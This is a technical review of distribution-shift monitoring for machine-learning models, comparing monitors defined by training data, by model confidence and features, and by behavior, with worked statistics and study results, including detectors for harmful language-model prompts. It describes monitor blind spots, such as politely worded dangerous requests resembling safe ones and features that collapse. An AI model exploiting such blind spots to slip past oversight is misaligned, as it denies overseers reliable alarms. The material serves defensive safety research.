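# Defining distribution shift for safety monitoring: by training data, by the model or by behavior

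## What a monitor is and three ways to define distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Test results apply only to the conditions of the test. A classifier that labels 95% of daylight photographs correctly may do far worse at night while its confidence scores stay just as high. Developers therefore often add a monitor, a second component that raises an alarm when the model's situation no longer resembles the one they prepared it for. Depending on the system, a person or a simpler fallback then takes control, or the developers retrain the model.

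Much of the theory of monitoring comes from engineers who work on aircraft, cars and robots. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a runtime monitor as a safety component that sits close to a perception model, detects its hazardous errors and alerts the rest of the system. Interest has since spread to AI systems in general. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops in 2025. NIST (2026) then reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

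The phrase "no longer resembles" is part of the trouble. An input that fails the comparison is usually called "out of distribution" (OOD). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of this term. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think the ambiguity is a risk, since people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

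### The parts of a monitor

The model $f$ takes an input $x$, such as an image, a prompt or a sensor reading, and returns an output $f(x)$. The correct answer, if the task has one, is $y$. The reference distribution $P$ is what the monitor treats as normal. In practice, this is the training set or a separate calibration set that developers collect to tune the monitor. The deployment distribution $Q$ is what the model receives in use. Strictly, both are probability distributions over pairs of inputs and correct answers. The monitor has only a finite sample from $P$ and the data that has arrived so far from $Q$, which usually comes without correct answers.

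The reference needs to be chosen carefully because a training set can include data from outside the system's intended operating conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in their initial training set fell within the operating conditions they had set for the landing system. They removed the rest first, because a monitor that used the whole set as its reference would have treated those images as normal too.

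The monitor gives each case a score $s(x)$, higher for stranger cases, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score can be computed from the input alone, the model's activations (the numbers its internal layers compute) or its outputs. Lowering $\tau$ catches more of the cases that matter but also causes more needless alarms.

Some monitors check each input separately, while others test whether the recent inputs in a stream, taken together, could plausibly have come from $P$. A single-input monitor can act before the model's answer has any effect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that, on satellite and aerial images, most of the single-input detectors in one software library took a few milliseconds or less per image, while detectors that work on windows of data had to wait for the window to fill.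 Stream monitors also need their own measure of false alarms, because a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), for example, uses a calibration set as the reference and controls the average run length, which is the average time the monitor runs on unshifted data before its first false alarm.

### Four kinds of shift

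The standard terms for shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, so $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ but $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Trees look different at night, but their correct label is still "tree".

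In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, $Q(y) \neq P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. For example, a pedestrian detector might be moved to a country with more pedestrians. If it missed one pedestrian in fifty before the move, it still does, but it misses more pedestrians per day.

In a semantic shift, the model receives inputs whose correct answer is not among those it can give. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the example of a frog shown to a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog".

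In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$, and the inputs may look ordinary. For example, the drone's control system includes a learned model of how the aircraft will move in response to a command. As the drone's actuators wear out, the same command produces a different motion.

The meanings of these terms vary between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) groups semantic and concept shift under one heading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift. This report uses semantic shift in the narrower sense of new classes only, as does *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

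Whether an alarm can work depends on the kind of shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested stream alarms on decision models built from language models. The alarms kept a running total of how far recent scores exceeded their normal level. At full severity, they caught 97–100% of the streams that changed domain or introduced new classes, within 2 to 13 items. When only the proportions of the classes changed, alarms based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the text caught 0–1%. Each item still looked normal and the model's confidence did not drop, so detecting this shift required a separate test on the labels.

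None of the four is harmful in itself, since the model may still perform well at night. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error or risk beyond a stated tolerance, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) bases a stream alarm on this definition. The alarm compares the model's expected loss at time $t$ with its loss under nominal conditions, where its performance is known to be satisfactory, and ignores changes in the data that leave the loss roughly unchanged.

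### Three definitions of "out of distribution"

Under a data-relative definition, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the distribution that produced the reference data, whatever the model does with it. Under a model-relative definition, an input is OOD if the model's confidence, outputs or internal features are unusual on it. Under a behavior-relative definition, an input is OOD if the model's behavior on the reference data does not carry over to it.

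These definitions disagree even on simple inputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes a runway photograph with an eagle in one corner, given to a model trained on images without eagles. Strictly, the photograph could never have come from the training distribution, yet one would expect the model to locate the runway easily. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite failure. A cat-or-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane, and a monitor that uses only the classifier's confidence would then let the airplane through. Model-relative monitors are circular in this way because the model's own outputs help determine where the model is trusted.

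"Behavior is preserved" can mean that the model is still correct, $f(x) = y$, or that it still acts as a reference version of it did. Guérin and colleagues call the search for inputs that fail the first test out-of-model-scope detection. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) define the second meaning precisely in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They give the same stream of prompts to a baseline model $M$ and a current model $M'$, score every response between 0 and 1 for some behavior such as toxicity, and compare the two distributions of scores. The audit raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$. It requires a function that scores the behavior, but no correct answers.

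The two readings differ in the case of the worn actuators. The drone's motion model has not changed, so it acts exactly as before, but its predictions are now wrong. Similarly, a language model that can name a country's prime minister will be wrong once an election has replaced that person. The question is ordinary, and the model gives the same name with the same confidence, as would a stored copy of it. Neither a data-relative monitor nor a model-relative one has anything to react to, and a comparison with the baseline shows no change. Detecting the error requires new information about the world.

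A model's behavior can also change because fine-tuning corrected an old mistake. The new version then behaves differently from the reference but is correct more often, and an audit for changed behavior may well raise an alarm. A regulator who certified one particular version probably wants that alarm, but others may not, depending on why they are monitoring the model.

### Counting good and bad alarms

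Measuring a monitor requires first deciding which cases it should catch, called the positives. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by positives. A monitor's operating point is its true-positive and false-positive rates at its deployed threshold. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing requirements as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

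AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the monitor does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates positives from negatives perfectly. Since a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, a high AUROC does not guarantee that it performs well at that threshold.

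An invented example shows how much the choice of positives matters. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 prompts. It misclassifies 160 (2%) of the 8,000 that resemble its training data and 300 (15%) of the 2,000 in a new format, so the shift is real and harmful. It still classifies the other 1,700 prompts in the new format correctly. Three monitors run on the classifier, and the positives are its 460 errors.

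| Monitor (invented figures) | Prompts flagged | Errors caught | Needless alarms | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect data-relative monitor | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 65% | 15% | 18% |
| Confidence monitor | 600 | 230 | 370 | 50% | 38% | 4% |
| Perfect correctness monitor | 460 | 460 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The data-relative monitor flags every prompt in the new format and nothing else, so it makes no mistakes by its own definition, and its AUROC is 1 with "new format" as the positive class. With "error" as the positive class, the AUROC of the same alarms falls to about 0.74. However well it is built, this monitor cannot catch the 160 errors on familiar prompts. The confidence monitor flags the prompts on which the classifier is least sure. It is imperfect by any of the definitions, but the share of its alarms that catch errors is more than twice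 as large as the data-relative monitor's. The correctness monitor is an ideal for comparison, because building it would require knowing the right answer to every prompt, which would leave little use for the classifier.

Whether the data-relative monitor or the confidence monitor is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missed errors reduce safety, while needless alarms reduce availability, the system's readiness to do its job. Guerin and colleagues measure these effects as safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct answers needlessly rejected), which in the simplest case are shares of all inputs. These are 3%, 1.6% and 17% for the data-relative monitor, and 2.3%, 2.3% and 3.7% for the confidence monitor. Per 10,000 inputs, the data-relative monitor catches 70 more errors but raises 1,330 more needless alarms, or 19 for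 each extra error caught. Despite its low precision, it is the better choice if a missed error does more harm than 19 needless alarms.

The harm from a real monitor's errors is harder to estimate, because one alarm can have long consequences. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that stopped for good at the first alarm from its pedestrian-detection monitor. The monitor needlessly rejected only 6.5% of frames, but it cut the car's availability by 80% and prevented only half of the accidents. A needless alarm can itself be dangerous. For example, a drone that rejects a good landing zone during an emergency landing may not find another.

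Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common errors are. If the classifier made only 10 errors in 10,000 prompts, a confidence monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate as before would catch 5 of them and raise about 387 false alarms, for a precision of about 1%.

The runway study by Dario and colleagues provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. Their model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. A data-relative monitor checked whether each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges fell within the range in the training data. It caught errors on 4.1% of all images and needlessly rejected 15.0%. A model-relative monitor checked whether the values in the model's last layer before the output fell within the range seen for correct detections. It caught errors on 4.0% of all images and needlessly rejected 6.6%. Both monitors therefore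 had a recall of about 20%, well below that of the invented monitors, and their precision was 21% and 38% respectively. Together they caught errors on 7.1% of all images, nearly the sum of their separate catches, so they mostly caught different errors.

Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog without adjusting the monitors. In the heaviest fog, the data-relative monitor caught 96% of the model's errors but also rejected 94% of the images that the model had handled correctly, because it was detecting fog. The model-relative monitor caught 27% of the errors and rejected 13% of the correct cases. An operating point measured under one set of conditions may therefore be a poor guide to performance under another, which is a problem because a monitor's purpose is to notice when conditions change.

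## Defining shift by the training data

A data-relative monitor needs a rule for deciding when an input is too different from the reference data. It could flag an input that has a low probability density, lies outside the support of the reference distribution, lies outside the convex hull of the reference examples, or belongs to a class with no reference examples. These rules often give different results for the same input.

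### Density, support, convex hull and new classes

The density $p(x)$ measures how much probability the reference distribution places around $x$. A density monitor fits a model of $p(x)$ to the reference data and flags any input whose estimated density is below a cutoff. If the cutoff leaves 95% of the reference data unflagged, the monitor flags about one in twenty ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues point out that an input from a low-density region may just be rare, without any shift in the distribution.

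The support is the set of inputs that the reference distribution can produce. An input outside it must have come from a different distribution, but a finite sample does not show where the support ends. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) approximate the support for language model prompts in *Trust The Typical*. They turn each reference prompt into a vector, draw a ball around it that reaches its $k$ nearest neighbors, and treat the union of the balls as the support. They also distinguish a support mismatch, in which some new prompts fall outside the support, from a density shift, in which the same kinds of prompts arrive in different proportions.

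The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the reference examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it, and many people assume that models fail when they extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues against this assumption, starting from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$, and almost surely outside it if $N$ is smaller. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and even a 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 dimensions.

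The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension $d$ even when the data fill only a thin, low-dimensional surface, as real images may within the space of all possible pixels. Balestriero and colleagues found this in simulations with data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through all $d$ dimensions. Replacing pixels with a network's learned features does not help much. When they used 10 of the 512 features that a pretrained image classifier computes, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. A hull monitor on raw images would flag nearly everything. Classifiers do well on test images like these, so lying outside the hull is little evidence that a model will fail.

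How far a test point lies from the hull may be more informative than whether it lies inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lie outside the hull of the training images, but not too far from it. It puts the extrapolation at about 27% of the hull's diameter. The hull can also be useful when computed on a few features. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the hull as a source of extra information about test points, but concludes that computing it is useless when there are more dimensions than examples.

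The new-class rule, which targets semantic shift, depends on labels rather than geometry. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a cat-or-dog classifier. The fox may look more like the training dogs than some unusual dog does, but it still belongs to a new class. Whether it should count as one depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues imagine a reference set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breed frequencies rates every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. That user should model only the categories "dog" and "cat". Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of OOD is up to the user, and that the right level of detail may be hard to specify even when the user knows what they want.

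### Why low density is a poor alarm

Density looks like the most principled of these rules, but it leaves out half of what a monitor needs to know. Let $\pi$ be the share of deployment inputs that are OOD, and let "ID" stand for in-distribution. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is OOD:

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

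Only the last factor depends on $x$, and a density monitor estimates only its denominator, the density of $x$ under the reference. An input that is rare in the reference can be even rarer everywhere else, in which case it probably came from the reference.

Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension. The reference data come from $N(0,1)$, a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, and the OOD data come from $N(2,1)$. The ratio of the OOD density to the reference density is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises steadily with $x$, so the best possible monitor flags large values. Suppose the monitor instead fits a model $N(\mu,1)$ to the reference data and flags values with low density, which are those far from $\mu$. The best fit is the true mean, $\mu = 0$. This monitor ranks $-1.5$ and $1.5$ as equally anomalous, although the density ratio is about 400 times higher at $1.5$.

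A short calculation shows that moving $\mu$ to the left worsens the model's fit but improves its detection of OOD data. The last column gives the result if the OOD data come from the other side.

| Center of the fitted model | AUROC, OOD data from $N(2,1)$ | AUROC, OOD data from $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0$ (exact fit) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| $\mu = -1$ | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| $\mu \to -\infty$ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

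So the best detector is infinitely far from the best model of the data. It works only because someone knew which side the OOD data would come from. When no one knows this in advance, the exact fit is a compromise, and no amount of reference data can reveal the side.

A second problem is that density depends on the units or coordinates used to record the data. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. A reading of 0.9 then has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks stranger. Storing $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead keeps the same information but changes the densities. With $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere, so no reading looks stranger than any other. With $x^4$, the original reading of 0.1 has density 50 and the original reading of 0.9 has density about 0.6, so 0.9 now looks stranger.

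Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a general problem. Applying an invertible map $f$ to the data divides the density at $x$ by the factor by which $f$ stretches space there. Under weak assumptions, some map makes any given density uniform, and others can produce any ranking of points by density. The failure therefore remains even if the model of $p(x)$ is perfect. The ratio $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})/p(x)$ avoids this problem because the stretching factor cancels. Text partly avoids it because relabeling discrete tokens does not change their probabilities, but text is still subject to the first problem.

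A better density model can also be a worse detector in practice. Li and colleagues trained generative models of several sizes on photographs of celebrities and used the models' densities to detect images from CIFAR-10. Detection was poor for the models with the worst fit, improved as the fit improved, and eventually got worse again as the fit improved further.

Some researchers test for typicality instead. Most samples from a bell curve with a large number of dimensions $d$ lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the center, and almost none lie at the center, although the density is highest there. A typicality test would therefore flag a point at the center. Li and colleagues object that distance is an arbitrary choice of measure. The average of a sample's coordinates is also nearly constant, at about 0, and by that measure the center is typical. Le Lan and Dinh add that tests based on typical density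 values also fail when the coordinates are changed.

A more direct remedy is to estimate the missing numerator. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) does this with two versions of a language model, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model stands in for the reference and the pretrained one for text in general, so the score is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x).$$

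A long or clumsy sentence is improbable under both models, so the subtraction removes much of that effect. The method needs no further training and works surprisingly well. Ganguly and colleagues object that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the pretrained model has to cover every kind of anomaly. The second objection is the numerator problem again, since somebody has to guess what "elsewhere" looks like.

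### Comparing two samples

A monitor that looks at many inputs at once can avoid part of this difficulty, because it only has to test whether the whole batch could plausibly have come from the reference, not identify where each input came from. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of such a test on images.

The test first reduces each image to a few numbers, because comparing raw pixels works poorly. These can be the image's main components of variation, the compressed code from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input), or the probabilities that a trained classifier assigns to its classes. For each of the $K$ numbers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the reference data and the new batch, and converts that gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that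 large if nothing had changed. Since $K$ tests give $K$ chances of a false alarm, the procedure reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. With ten class probabilities and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cutoff is 0.005.

The classifier's own probabilities were the best reduction overall. Across simulated shifts on handwritten digits and small photographs, testing them detected 19% of shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Testing raw pixels detected 3%, 36%, 54% and 72%. The test on probabilities often detected strong shifts within 20 images, but it caught only about half of the weak ones even with 10,000. Any reduction can also miss some shifts, because different inputs can map to the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter unless an attacker is exploiting it, and do not offer the method as a defense against attacks.

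With enough data, the test has the opposite problem and detects harmless differences. The training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are supposed to share one distribution, but the procedure found a shift between them. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open, and a direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. This shift did not harm the classifier, and neither did a much more visible one in a collection of photographed objects, where the reference set showed each object from one half of a full turn and the new batch showed it from the other half.

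Rabanser and colleagues propose a check for whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones, pick the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and have someone label only those. If the original model is inaccurate on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, the check distinguished harmful from harmless shifts and needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. It probably overstates the harm when a shift is strong in a few inputs and mild in the rest, because it tests only the most unusual ones. It also departs from the data-relative definition, because its result depends on whether the model is right.

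### Betting on a stream

False alarms accumulate when such a test is run repeatedly on a stream of data. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a fresh batch every day, raises a false alarm about every 20 days. The usual guarantees also require the developers to choose in advance what the test will measure. If they choose a narrow measure, the test misses shifts they didn't anticipate, but a broad measure takes longer to detect any shift.

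*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* addresses both problems by treating monitoring as gambling against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each new observation $X_t$ arrives, an algorithm studies the earlier ones and chooses a function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after a shift than before. For restaurant reviews, $f_t$ might be the probability that a review mentions the atmosphere. The return on the bet is the value of $f_t$ on the new observation minus its average over a calibration set of $m$ unshifted examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$:

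$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)$$

The algorithm's wealth $M_t$ starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction staked, 0.5 in the experiments. The added 1 is a new unit of money at every step, which is there because the shift could begin at any time. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the calibration average is 0.3 and every new review scores 0.9, each bet multiplies the money by 1.3, and the wealth passes 300 after 17 reviews.

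The guarantee follows from the fairness of the bets. If nothing has changed, the new observation and the calibration examples come from the same distribution, so the expected return is zero whatever function the algorithm chose. Expected wealth then grows only by the unit added at each step, so the average wealth at an alarm cannot exceed the average number of steps taken. Since an alarm requires wealth of at least $1/\alpha$, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$. A calibration average only estimates the true mean, so the guarantee strictly holds only in the limit of large $m$. In simulations, 30 examples were enough, and false alarms came too early only with 10 examples and a target run length of 10,000.

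The proof also assumes that the observations are independent and that $f_t$ is chosen without using the calibration set. Independence may fail in practice, for instance when one user sends fifty similar prompts in a row.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A monitor given the true direction of the shift detected it fastest. The next fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews. It soon found the right question and was only slightly slower. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the shift was slow by comparison, so knowing the topic in advance did not guarantee a good measure.

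The method was also tried on real data from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. The vendor had updated the scribe's model without disclosing details. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, though this time monitors that used numerical representations of the text did better than the one based on questions. The questions still helped to identify what had changed. On average, those about unneeded content in the drafts, or its removal, applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved, so the monitors had correctly detected a change, and it was a beneficial one.

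### Whose training data counts for a language model

All of these methods need a reference dataset. For a small image classifier, the obvious choice is its training set. The candidates for a language model are its pretraining text, its smaller post-training set and, often, a calibration set used only for the monitor.

Pretraining text is the most literal choice of training data and the hardest to use. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that such broad corpora have blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution. To get a clear case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, then adds typos. The stories contain essentially no typos, so the typos are certainly new to the model. Nobody outside the developer can be that certain about a commercial model. *OODBench* (2026), a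 benchmark for models that read images and text, estimates how much its unusual images overlap with the training data of open models, and concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten of these models. For closed models, it needs a separate argument that builds on the open ones.

Pretraining can also change which shifts a monitor detects. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on images that were OOD relative to their final training set, but some of the classifiers had been pretrained on those images. These classifiers were much better at detecting the images as OOD, even though by the literal definition the images were no longer OOD for them.

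Pretraining text is probably the wrong reference for safety, even where it is known. Text from the web includes threats, scams and malicious code, so a prompt that contains them may be in-distribution. Data from post-training or fine-tuning are closer to the intended use. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news that receives a cooking recipe. The underlying language model's pretraining text may well include thousands of recipes, but a recipe is outside the news summarization task.

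A calibration set lets developers choose what counts as normal. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 safe prompts from three public instruction datasets. Their monitor, T3, converts a prompt into vectors with three text encoders, takes four measurements of each vector's position relative to its neighbors, and flags the prompt if the resulting 12 numbers are unusual for safe prompts. Its training data includes no harmful examples. T3 still scores inputs by density or a closely related measure, but in coordinates that its designers chose because they expected harmful prompts to stand out there.

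They often do, though not always. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval benchmark, the better version of T3 flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts. When set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, it flagged 45% of safe prompts, which was still the lowest rate among the systems compared. On BeaverTails, another safety benchmark, the figure was 88%. A politely worded request for something dangerous can look much like a harmless one. The good results may also be partly due to where the prompts came from. The safe test prompts came from the same instruction datasets as the reference, while the harmful ones came from other collections. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a monitor could do well there by telling tweets from instructions.

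The choice of reference also determines which parts of a system the monitor can cover. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can begin in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy. A reference made only of prompts covers only drift in the prompts. The clinical monitor could detect a change in the scribe's model because its reference contained drafts and corrections.

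### The case for a data-relative alarm

The definition can be useful for safety despite the harmless alarms in these experiments. A developer's test results stop applying once the deployment distribution moves away from the reference, even if the model is doing well. After a data-relative alarm, it is therefore reasonable for the developer to gather new evidence before anything goes wrong.

Shift from the training data is also easy to measure, because the measurement needs no correct answers and can be made before the model responds. The monitor may not need the raw text either. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitor for an application with hundreds of millions of users that, because of strict privacy rules, works entirely on structured descriptions of the data.

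The other advantage is that the monitor can be independent of the model. If the monitor uses a separate representation of the data, as T3 does, it is unaffected when the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. This independence is only partial, because a separate encoder has its own training data and blind spots. Developers may also give up some independence for better detection, as *Failing Loudly* did in tests that compared images using the classifier's own probabilities.

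## Defining shift by the model's confidence and internal features

A model-relative monitor lacks most of that independence because it scores each input with numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. It therefore usually takes little compute to run and needs no separate model of the data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 such scores. The best-known ones use a classifier's confidence, the overall size of its outputs, the position of its internal features, or the disagreement between several versions of the classifier.

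### Confidence, energy, distance and disagreement

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one number for each class, the logit $g_k(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's maximum softmax probability usually serves as its confidence. (A language model can also state its confidence in words, which is a separate signal.) The monitor uses $s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, so that stranger inputs should score higher. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using this score to find both misclassified and OOD inputs. Its experiments showed that the maximum probability is a poor measure of confidence, but that errors and OOD inputs tend to get lower values than correct predictions do, and this ordering is enough for monitoring.

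Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 4 give a confidence of 99.97%, and so do logits of 5 and −3. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, also takes account of their overall size:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k(x)/T}$$

With the temperature $T$ set to 1, the energies in the example are about −12 and −5, so the second input looks more unusual. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of OOD images accepted was on average 18 percentage points lower with the energy score than with softmax. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a theoretical link between energy and the density of the inputs. The link is weak for an ordinary classifier because adding the same amount to every logit changes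 the energy but not the probabilities, so the usual training loss doesn't tie the energy to the density. Even if energy tracked density closely, low density would be a poor warning sign.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features $e(x)$, the vector of numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The monitor computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

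$$s(x) = \min_c \, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance in units of the features' normal spread in each direction. A displacement of 3 adds 1 to the score in a direction where features usually vary by 3, but 36 in a direction where they usually vary by 0.5.

Measuring disagreement requires several versions of the model, such as an ensemble of separately trained networks. More generally, a distribution $q$ over the parameters $\theta$ represents which versions are plausible given the training data. The uncertainty in their averaged prediction then has two parts:

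$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the right parameters would reveal about the label. Suppose two networks each give a blurry photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. The total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the data. If one network instead gives "cat" a probability of 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, their average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing which network is right.

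| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Is the model unsure which of its labels to assign? |
| Energy | Are the model's logits low overall? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Are the features far from those of every training class? |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Do the models that fit the training data disagree about the label? |

None of these questions is whether the input came from a different distribution.

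### Familiar features and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes errors that a better formula cannot remove. A network learns the features that separate its training classes, and training does not reward learning others. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which researchers call feature collapse. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

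Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and tested them on three collections of OOD images. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both normal and OOD images. No real monitor would have these OOD examples, so the oracle's performance approximates the best that any feature-based method could achieve. On the harder collections, such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains only classes outside the thousand, the oracle could not clearly separate normal images from OOD ones. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

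Real monitors perform much worse than the oracle, mostly because they cannot identify which features matter. The Mahalanobis score uses every direction in feature space. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting pictures of textures, or of plants and animals. In another test, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they made $\Sigma$ less accurate by blending it with a matrix that treats all directions alike.

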